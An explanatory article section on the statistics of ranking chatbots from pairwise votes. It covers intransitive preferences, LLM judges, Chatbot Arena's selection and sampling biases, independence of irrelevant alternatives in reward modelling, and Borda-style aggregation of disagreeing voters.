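Six of the eight students in the main experiment violated weak transitivity, five of them by a statistically significant amount. However, Tversky had picked these eight from 18 because they had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session. The experiment tested whether reliable cycles can occur and doesn't estimate how common they are. *Risky decision making* reports that later authors also disputed the statistics, partly because the analysis didn't properly allow for people whose preferences change between trials.

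*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates that objection with a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets a student at the nearest of three places. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. The professor therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These are the win rates of the 6–3 cycle, but the professor's preferences are transitive on each day.

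Mixing transitive preferences can't produce every pattern. The choice rates must satisfy the triangle inequality,

pAB + pBC − pAC ≤ 1,

for every three options. A cycle at 67% just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and a cycle at 70% would violate it. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Violations of the inequality turned up about as often as a test with a 5% error rate would produce by chance.

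This is a better defense of people's rationality than of the Bradley–Terry model. The professor's preferences are consistent, but no set of strengths reproduces the resulting choices. Votes pooled from people with different tastes can form a cycle in the same way.

Other researchers have continued to look for cycles in individual people's preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox in which one random number is more likely than not to exceed a second, the second to exceed a third, and the third to exceed the first. In their experiment, a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference.

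The same paradox could affect chatbots even if voters never made a mistake. Suppose each chatbot's answers have one of three quality scores with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. If voters always pick the better answer, A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The models form a cycle even though all their answers can be ranked on a single scale.

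Cycles in people's choices seem uncommon outside experiments designed to find them. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found little evidence against weak transitivity but ample evidence against strong transitivity. The latter is a problem for the Bradley–Terry model because its product rule is even stricter than strong transitivity.

### Cycles in model judges

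Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than recruiting people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges of other chatbots' answers. Across four sets of three chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, and the rate was highest when all three chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for each pair. This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the answers apart and mostly followed biases such as a preference for one position, although position bias was not the only cause of the intransitivity.

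The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts. Among 20 chatbots, which form 1,140 sets of three, they found no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Milder inconsistencies remained, and a ranking based on win rates against a single baseline model depended on which baseline was used. To address this, Xu and colleagues compared every pair of chatbots and fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (Kendall's τ) from 0.82 to 0.86. The fit helped even though the judge was not fully transitive, because each chatbot's score now depended on many opponents.

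*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that, for a dozen baselines, τ between the single-baseline ranking and the all-pairs ranking was between 0.91 and 0.96, so about 2% to 5% of model pairs changed order. The same single-baseline rankings agreed much less with Arena's human ranking, with τ between 0.43 and 0.54. In these cases, the choice of baseline mattered less than the difference between the judge's preferences and people's.

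A judge that produces fewer cycles isn't necessarily better. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that letting judges reason in writing before comparing two answers made them more accurate but less transitive. It also reports an intransitivity rate of only 2% for one set of GPT-4o labels.

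Attempts to remove the cycles have had mixed results. According to *ELSPR* (2025), changing the judge's prompt has helped little, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) still describes inconsistent cycles as pervasive. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as a sign of unreliable judgements, which it filters out. It acknowledges that some cycles reflect valid preferences, for example when one answer is more accurate and another is better in some other way, and that the filter may discard these.

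### Telling a cycle from noise

Chance often produces cycles among evenly matched competitors. If three models are equally good and each pair meets nine times, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. The 6–3 cycle is also weak evidence by itself. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the best Bradley–Terry fit with a model that gives each pair its own win rate yields a p-value of 0.08, which means that results at least this far from the product rule would occur about 8% of the time if the rule held. If the same cycle had scores of 60–30 in all three pairs, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

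The number of cycles is a poor measure of how badly transitivity fails. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who always prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the person prefers 0 over 2, there is one cycle of three. If the person instead prefers 0 over 101, there are 100 such cycles, although reversing a single preference would restore the order in either case.

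Daynauth and colleagues searched Arena's votes for sets of three models in which the first had won most of its battles against the second, and the second most of its battles against the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept the three in that order 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo. The other 23% are not all cycles, since some probably come from pairs with few votes, where the majority was due to luck and the ranking correctly reversed it.

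Most formal tests start from the hypothesis that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. If such a test finds no violation, there may be too little data to detect one. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, so the data must provide evidence that it holds.

Suppose the results suggest the order A, B, C. If the three actually form a cycle, either A's lead over C is due to chance, or A's lead over B and B's lead over C both are. The test measures how improbable each explanation is and uses the less improbable one. With more than three competitors, it repeats this for every set of three and uses the result that gives the weakest evidence for transitivity. It accepts transitivity at the 5% level if the final statistic exceeds 4.23.

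If the observed win rate is 60% in all three pairs, this takes about 105 votes per pair. If it is 51%, which is typical at the top of a chatbot leaderboard, it takes more than 10,000. Toyoda's theory also assumes that every pair meets equally often, which isn't true on Arena. So even if the leading chatbots do have a transitive order, we should not expect proof of it.

These tests check for weak transitivity, and data can pass them and still violate the product rule. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test for the Bradley–Terry model itself and finds that it works with a similar amount of data to that needed to estimate the strengths.

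### A ranking part and a cyclic part

The Hodge decomposition measures the size of a departure from the product rule. It starts from the log-odds for every pair, written ℓij, and splits each into two parts:

ℓij = (si − sj) + cij.

The difference si − sj is the ranking part, and cij is the cyclic part. If every pair counts equally, si is the average of i's log-odds against all N competitors, counting zero for i against itself. The cyclic parts then sum to zero for each competitor, so they don't affect its average.

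In Xing's example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The averages are 0.27 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.80 for C. The split is as follows:

| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The sum of the squared log-odds equals the sum of the squares of the two parts. In this example, the cyclic part makes up 31% of that total, even though the majorities have a clear order. It makes up 100% in the 6–3 cycle and zero under the Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share therefore measures how far the results depart from the product rule, not how many comparisons form cycles.

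The ranking part puts B 46 points ahead of A, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit to the same balanced results gave 21. They differ because the decomposition averages log-odds while the fit matches win totals, and the logistic curve relating the two is not a straight line. Okahara and colleagues note that, in general, a balanced design no longer guarantees that the Bradley–Terry fit recovers the ranking part when the data are wins and losses.

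Okahara and colleagues' own model estimates the strengths and the cycles together. It adds a cyclic term to the difference in strengths, along with covariates for each pair that can explain some of the ranking or some of the cycles. With many competitors, the cyclic term has far more parameters than the strengths do, so it could easily fit noise. A prior distribution therefore pulls the cyclic term towards zero unless the data clearly support a cycle.

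Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a probability for each level of transitivity, such as a 70% probability that strong transitivity holds, where a test would give only a yes or no. If the evidence doesn't support a full ranking, the method can sort competitors into blocks and leave the order within each block unspecified. Okahara and colleagues applied it to dominance contests between animals, so its value for chatbot votes is still untested.

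### Tests on Arena's votes

Xing applied the Hodge decomposition to Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes without ties on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. To find out how much of that was noise, Xing simulated votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

This is good evidence that one strength per model doesn't reproduce the votes exactly, but the result depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half-wins, as Arena does, the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.06. Xing suggests that voters sometimes miss differences that are hard to see, which would distort the votes on some pairs more than others. The votes can't confirm this, since pooling different prompts and voters could have the same effect.

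After a correction for noise, the misfit was about 0.0013 bits per vote. For evenly matched models, that corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate, or 15 points on the rating scale. This error is small compared with the gap between a strong model and a weak one, but larger than many gaps at the top of the leaderboard.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) tested the product rule on 1.8 million Arena votes by comparing each pair's direct results with the prediction from their battles against shared opponents. For models from different families, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the predicted ones, very close to the ratio of 1 that the Bradley–Terry model implies. For two versions of the same model, the direct log-odds were 1.28 times the predicted ones.

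Llama 3 70B, for example, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The product rule fails here without any cycle, since the larger model is favored in both the actual and implied results. Bakshi and colleagues say the gap arises because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters who notice a difference tend to agree on which answer is better.

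### When one number is enough

There is good evidence that Arena's overall order is a useful summary, even if the model behind it is false. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the strengths to account for related models, the strengths moved by 2.2 points on average and none moved by more than 8. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, for which the product rule worked well on average. They also tried more flexible statistical models that allow cycles, which reduced the average prediction error on new votes by at most 0.02%. Most of that error comes from the unpredictability of individual votes, which no model can remove, so the percentage understates the possible improvement. Even so, large and stable cycles should have produced a bigger gain.

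If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks competitors in order of their average win rate against all the others, even when the product rule fails. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, which Fang and colleagues present as an alternative for data that the Bradley–Terry model can't describe. Readers can therefore interpret a balanced leaderboard as a ranking by average results against a particular pool, even if some models form cycles.

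This defence weakens as the schedule becomes less balanced, because the Bradley–Terry model uses the product rule to adjust for harder opponents. Its prediction for two models that have never been compared directly depends entirely on that rule.

The Bradley–Terry model works better for ranking the whole field than for comparing a particular pair. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should collect direct votes between the two. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, predictions based on votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off for related models, however many votes there were. About 400 direct votes reduce the typical sampling error to the same size, and more votes reduce it further.

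If cycles were large, an average would hide the information users need most, and a table of pairwise win rates would be more useful than a ranking. People who train language models face the same choice, and some methods replace the single score with a game between policies.

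## Three kinds of independence

Writers on the Bradley–Terry model use the word "independence" for three different assumptions. The first is that votes are independent of one another, so chance variation in one vote doesn't help predict chance variation in the next. The second is that nobody looks at the results before deciding what to compare or publish. The third is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Each assumption can fail while the others hold, and each failure causes different problems.

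### Votes that resemble one another

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of individual results, which is correct only if the results are independent once we know the strengths. Several votes from one person can break this assumption. Someone who dislikes long answers will repeatedly vote against wordy models, so we learn less about the public from ten of that person's votes than from ten votes by ten people.

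Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose each person casts m votes on the same pair of models, each vote has variance v, and any two votes by the same person have correlation ρ. The variance of one person's total is then mv + m(m − 1)ρv, where the second term comes from the pairs of votes. Under independence it would be mv. The ratio between them is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

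For example, ten votes per person with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. Intervals should then be about 38% wider (√1.9 ≈ 1.38), and 10,000 votes carry about as much information as 5,300 independent ones.

The design effect is larger when some people vote more than others, because m in the formula becomes Σm²/Σm, which gives more weight to people who vote often. If 90 people vote once and ten people vote 91 times each, the average is still ten votes per person, but Σm²/Σm is about 83, and the design effect rises from 1.9 to 9.2.

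Arena's random choice of models somewhat reduces the effect of repeated votes by the same person, because those votes affect a model's score mainly through the battles in which that model took part. If Arena drew evenly from 100 models, someone who cast ten votes would see a given model only 0.2 times on average, and the design effect for its score would be close to 1. Someone who cast 1,000 votes would see it about 20 times. In a test with only two models, every vote involves both of them, so random draws don't reduce the effect.

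Prompts also repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the AI company Cohere had received through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. If one model always solves a popular puzzle and another always fails it, a hundred votes on that puzzle carry little more information than one. Arena has since strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, although reworded versions of a puzzle may still get through.

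Whether repetition is a problem depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure average performance on the prompts Arena's users send, a puzzle that makes up 1% of those prompts should get 1% of the weight. If it is meant to measure how well a model solves puzzles in general, all the votes on that puzzle form one cluster. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found that this choice can decide whether a lead looks real. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on fixed test questions, the third-placed model's lead over a neighbouring rival was statistically clear when they treated every question as independent, but not when they treated each of the 57 subjects in one test as a cluster.

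The confidence intervals from earlier sections are easy to adapt. The adapted sandwich formula adds up the influence of each person's votes before squaring, and the adapted bootstrap draws people instead of votes. Both methods require knowing who cast each vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) used a public release of about 140,000 Arena votes that gives the time, language and task category of each vote but not the voter's identity, so the paper treated every vote as coming from a different user.

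Outsiders can use that release to check whether votes differ by language or by time, but they can't work out how many votes each person cast or how strongly those votes agree. They also can't measure how often prompts repeat, because Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes, according to Singh and colleagues. Arena, however, filters out users with anomalous voting patterns, so it must be able to link at least some votes to the people who cast them, and it could publish intervals clustered by user.

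### Publishing the best of several results

If a developer sees several scores and publishes the highest, that score will be biased upward, and widening its interval doesn't correct the bias. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model under different code names, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The chance that all ten errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single error. The largest error therefore averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest score is about 7.7 points too high on average.

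| Identical variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points |

The published interval does not account for selecting the highest score. With ten copies, a 95% interval around that score contains the true score only about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰).

Real variants usually differ in quality, so some of the gain is genuine. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is still 5. The winner's published score will be about 17 points above the average variant's true score. About 14 of those points reflect a better model, and about 3 are luck.

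Singh and colleagues studied how much of this selection happened on Arena. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear in few battles. They gathered records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

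"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Developers could test these variants side by side and didn't have to publish the results. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and Meta's may be atypical because the study coincided with a major launch. Even so, a developer with 27 variants had many to choose from.

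How many points this was worth is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

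Arena's figure of 11 points is about right for luck alone. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, or about 12 if a quarter of the votes were ties. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points in their scores, and most of that spread would come from real differences between the variants. But 11 points still matters at the top of the leaderboard, where 7 points separated the first two models in November 2026.

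Singh and colleagues also ran a test on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models in between. The difference is 17 ± 30 points, so Arena was right to object that the intervals overlap and the scores are consistent with equal quality. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who published only the higher score would still have moved ahead of four models by luck. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That difference, 38 ± 34 points, probably reflects, in part, a real difference in quality.

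Arena's strongest argument is that the bias fades as new people vote on the released model. How fast it fades depends on whether the old votes stay in the fit. If they stay and a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes halve the error and 27,000 reduce it to about 1 point. Using only votes cast after the release would remove the bias at once. Arena can restrict votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards.

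Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI or OpenAI. If so, the charge of favouritism is weaker than the charge of selection. But equal access doesn't remove the selection effect, and it helps a university lab with one model much less than a company with dozens.

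### Unequal sampling and retired models

Developers choose which variants to release, but Arena decides how often each public model appears. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large labs often have several of them.

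Favouring strong models in this way conflicts with the standard theory, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, assumes that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the competitors' strengths. The schedule mainly affects precision if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but it can also change the ranking if the model is wrong, as it did in the cycles of the previous section.

Uneven sampling also gives some developers more data than others, which matters if they train on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Private variants added to the imbalance. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

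Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead, but most of this disagreement is about definitions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

Arena also retires models from battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear, with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models gone, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The lack of notice is a more serious problem than this gap, because developers and readers couldn't tell which scores were out of date.

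Retiring models can distort scores when the mix of prompts changes, as it did on Arena. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind but only 20% of the time on the other. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the task that suited B, and the next 1,000 mostly from the other. When D retired halfway through, B's early wins against D still counted, but B avoided the later losses. The final ranking was completely different from the one with D present throughout.

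A swing from 90% to 20% is extreme, so the simulation demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the error on Arena. A second simulation, with seven models, showed that rankings also become unreliable if retirements split the comparison graph. Singh and colleagues warn that this could happen on Arena but don't show that it has. Retired models' battles still link the other models, but those battles reflect an older mix of prompts.

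### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests, without allowing withdrawals, and to limit how many variants each provider can test, for example to three at a time. They also asked Arena to retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, choose battles based on which results are most uncertain, and list every model it removes.

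In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a model "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" label that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 applies to every model that was tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants. Arena doesn't state how many fresh votes a model needs before it loses this label.

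Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that offers early access on Arena and wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it retests the model. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it won't stop the test or withhold the result, so selective publication is no longer possible for these models.

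Before release, developers can still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw any of them. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants. Readers can tell from the preliminary label that a score may fall, but not how many candidates the developer chose the model from.

When a developer doesn't disclose how many variants it tested, Yang and Chen suggest calculating how many it could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically clear. The answer depends on how correlated the variants' errors are. If the errors have correlation ρ, the overstatement is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, because errors shared by all the variants don't affect which one the developer picks.

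Variants of one model tend to get the same benchmark questions wrong, so their errors are correlated. In Yang and Chen's examples, choosing among 27 such variants required as much caution as choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each variant is tested on different prompts and judged by different voters, so the errors should be closer to independent and luck should have a larger effect on the best variant's score. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards publish the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer fixed the list before seeing any results.

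Hidden variants matter only if a lead is statistically clear before allowing for them, and few leads are. Yang and Chen found that only three of 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard met that condition.

The effect of selection is easier to correct when everyone can see all the models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, on which 173 models had attempted 500 programming tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. The average excess over 5,000 such samples, multiplied by √(268/500) to match the full number of tasks, estimates how much luck inflates the top score. Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains keeps the method from treating tiny gaps between the leaders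 as real.

The correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction. Leaderboards based on votes could use a similar method, but the method needs every candidate's results, so it can't correct for variants that a developer kept private.

Voters can also introduce selection by deliberately voting to raise or lower a particular model, a risk that several research groups have documented.

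### Irrelevant alternatives

In 1959 Luce extended the logic of the Bradley–Terry model to choices among any number of options. Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. Luce's choice axiom states that the chance of choosing i from S is

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / Σk∈S P(k from T).

If some options disappear, the ones that remain keep their relative odds. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds exactly when every option has a worth γ such that

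P(i from S) = γi / Σk∈S γk.

When there are only two options, the choice rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. According to Sun and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues justified their 2017 reward model as a special case of this rule.

In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have equal worth, so the formula gives each of them a third of the commuters, and the share who drive falls from 50% to 33%. But a new colour of bus gives drivers no reason to switch, so it is more plausible that half of the commuters still drive and the rest split evenly between the buses. The odds of the car against the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which the axiom rules out.

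The formula fails because it treats the noise in each option as independent. The two buses share almost all of their noise, since anyone who doesn't want the red bus today won't want the blue one either. Luce recognised this problem and, as Hamilton and colleagues report, expected complex choices to depend on how people first group the options. Most commuters probably choose between car and bus before they think about colour.

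Pairwise data can count against the axiom, because the axiom implies the product rule and votes can violate that rule. But even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit doesn't confirm the axiom. Suppose we offer the commuters two options at a time, and they split evenly on every pair. Three equal worths fit these answers perfectly. Yet the same answers could come from commuters who would split into equal thirds if they had all three options, or who would split 50–25–25. We have to offer all three at once to find out which.

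Similarity between chatbots affects some pairwise votes. Bakshi and colleagues found larger gaps than expected between versions of the same chatbot. Shared noise would explain this, because it cancels when voters compare the two versions directly, making a small difference in quality easier to see.

The axiom's implications for larger sets don't matter in Arena's ordinary battles, because voters see only two answers. A near-copy of a popular chatbot can't split that chatbot's votes the way the blue bus splits the passengers. The problem arises when people choose among several answers at once, for example when a customer-service worker picks one of several replies suggested by a language model, and a developer uses those choices for training.

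Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, describe what can go wrong. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that uses reward models.) Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each person chooses among two answers of the more popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split their supporters and get 30% of the choices each, while the less popular answer gets 40%. A reward model that fits these shares gives the less popular answer the higher reward, by ln(4/3). If people had compared one answer of each kind, the more popular one would have had the higher reward, by ln(3/2).

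This gets worse the more often the popular kind appears among the options. Suppose a language model produces the popular kind 80% of the time. According to Xu, Dong and colleagues' formula, a reward model trained on choices among three answers favours the unpopular kind whenever the popular kind has less than 60% support. The threshold is 66% with four answers and 50%, as it should be, with two.

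They also tested this on a real reward model, using a single prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer agreed with the annotators on about 70% of test pairs. When each choice instead had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher and agreed with the annotators less than half the time.

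This failure occurs because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets the other 30%. The example uses only one prompt and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

Splitting each choice into pairs afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In ten choices, the GPT-3.5 answer wins three times and beats three rivals each time, which makes nine pairwise wins. It loses seven times, but each loss counts as only one pairwise loss, to the GPT-4 answer that was chosen. It therefore wins nine of its 16 pairs against GPT-4 answers. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would help. If those who like informative answers rank all three GPT-4 answers above the short GPT-3.5 answer, it wins only nine of 30 pairs.

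One family of training methods can fail even with pairs. These methods treat the probability that the policy gives to an answer as that answer's worth. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer the popular kind, so each popular answer should be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. If there are ten popular answers and N unpopular ones, all equally good within their kind, the policy gives a popular answer with probability

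(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + N) = 15/(15 + N).

With ten unpopular answers, this is 60%, which matches people's preferences. With 100 it falls to 13%, and with 1,000 to 1.5%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Each new wording of the unpopular answer works like another blue bus and takes probability away from the popular kind.

Xu, Dong and colleagues show that this affects two published methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration. They expect the problem to favour long answers, since there are far more ways to phrase a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one. In their simulations, the usual procedure avoided the problem. It fits a reward model to pairs and then trains the policy to produce answers with high rewards, and two wordings of the same answer get the same reward no matter how many other wordings exist.

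## One score for many judges and many prompts

Voters want different things from a chatbot, and different chatbots do well on different prompts. A single strength score averages over both kinds of variation. The way the Bradley–Terry fit averages can put a chatbot first even though most voters prefer another.

### Mixing two populations

Suppose half the voters are experts, for whom chatbots A, B and C have worths in the ratio 16:4:1, and the other half can't tell the chatbots apart and vote at random. Experts pick A over B 80% of the time and the others 50%, so A wins 65% of the votes. B beats C at the same rate. The product rule then predicts that A beats C 77.5% of the time. The true rate is 72.1%, the average of the experts' 94.1% and the others' 50%.

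Each half follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the combined votes don't. Fang and colleagues give the general formula for such a mixture:

P(A beats B) = Σh wh σ(θA⁽ʰ⁾ − θB⁽ʰ⁾),

where wh is the share of votes from group h and θ⁽ʰ⁾ are that group's strengths. The mixture averages probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model needs log-odds that add up along a chain. Because the logistic function is curved, averaging usually destroys that property unless the groups agree on every gap. Groups with opposing tastes can even produce cycles, as the professor's three teaching days did.

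If every pair meets equally often, fitting the model to these votes puts neighbouring chatbots 92 points apart. The gap is 241 points for the experts and zero for everyone else, so the fitted gap matches neither group. It is also smaller than the average of the two gaps, which is 120.

The two groups in this example differ only in how sharply they distinguish the chatbots. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, handle this case by giving each judge k a sharpness κk:

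P(judge k picks A over B) = σ(κk(θA − θB)).

A judge with a sharpness near zero votes almost at random and has little influence on the ranking. In simulations with such judges, the ordinary fit's 95% intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and more data made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. The method requires a record of which judge cast each vote, which is easy to keep when the judges are language models. It also assumes all judges agree on the order of the chatbots, so it can't represent groups with opposite preferences.

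### When the majority's favourite comes second

Now suppose 51% of judges rank A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A. A is most judges' first choice and beats each rival with 51% of the vote. If every pair is compared equally often, the fit still puts B first, 123 points ahead of A, and C last, another 139 points behind A.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
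| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B ranks first because a balanced fit gives the same ranking as the Borda count, and B's win rates add up to 1.49, compared with 1.02 for A and 0.49 for C.

One interpretation is that the fit overrides the majority. Most judges prefer A to B and most prefer A to C, but a ranking that is supposed to reflect their votes puts A second.

B can also be seen as the better compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 49% of judges rank A last. If B replaces A at the top, the winner is one place lower in the larger group's ranking and two places higher in the smaller group's.

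The case for compromise relies on places in a ranking to measure how much people care. If the 51% find B useless and the 49% hardly mind which chatbot they get, A is the better compromise, but the votes would be the same. The result also depends on C, because A beats B 51–49 without it. Every judge thinks C is worse than B, so it is odd that including C changes whether A or B wins.

The right reading depends on the purpose, as in Xing's example. A company choosing one chatbot for its staff may want one that few people dislike.

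### Hidden context and the Borda count

The Borda count is also an old election rule. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With 100 judges in the example, B gets 149 points, A gets 102 and C gets 49, which are the earlier totals multiplied by 100.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used this connection to study what reward models learn from people who disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions, or the day of the week. They prove that if pairs are equally common and the reward can take any value for each answer, the Bradley–Terry fit combines judgements from different contexts by Borda count.

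Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the one user in five who needs it and −1 unit to each of the others. The average benefit is 1.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against including it.

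Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each option's value in a given context with its percentile among all the options, then averages the percentiles. However much a group needs an answer, that answer can't score above the 100th percentile for that group. This hurts the low-income students, but it can also prevent a small faction with extreme views from dominating the result by caring more.

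If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted model still ranks the options by their average value. But no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee that ranking in general, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was.

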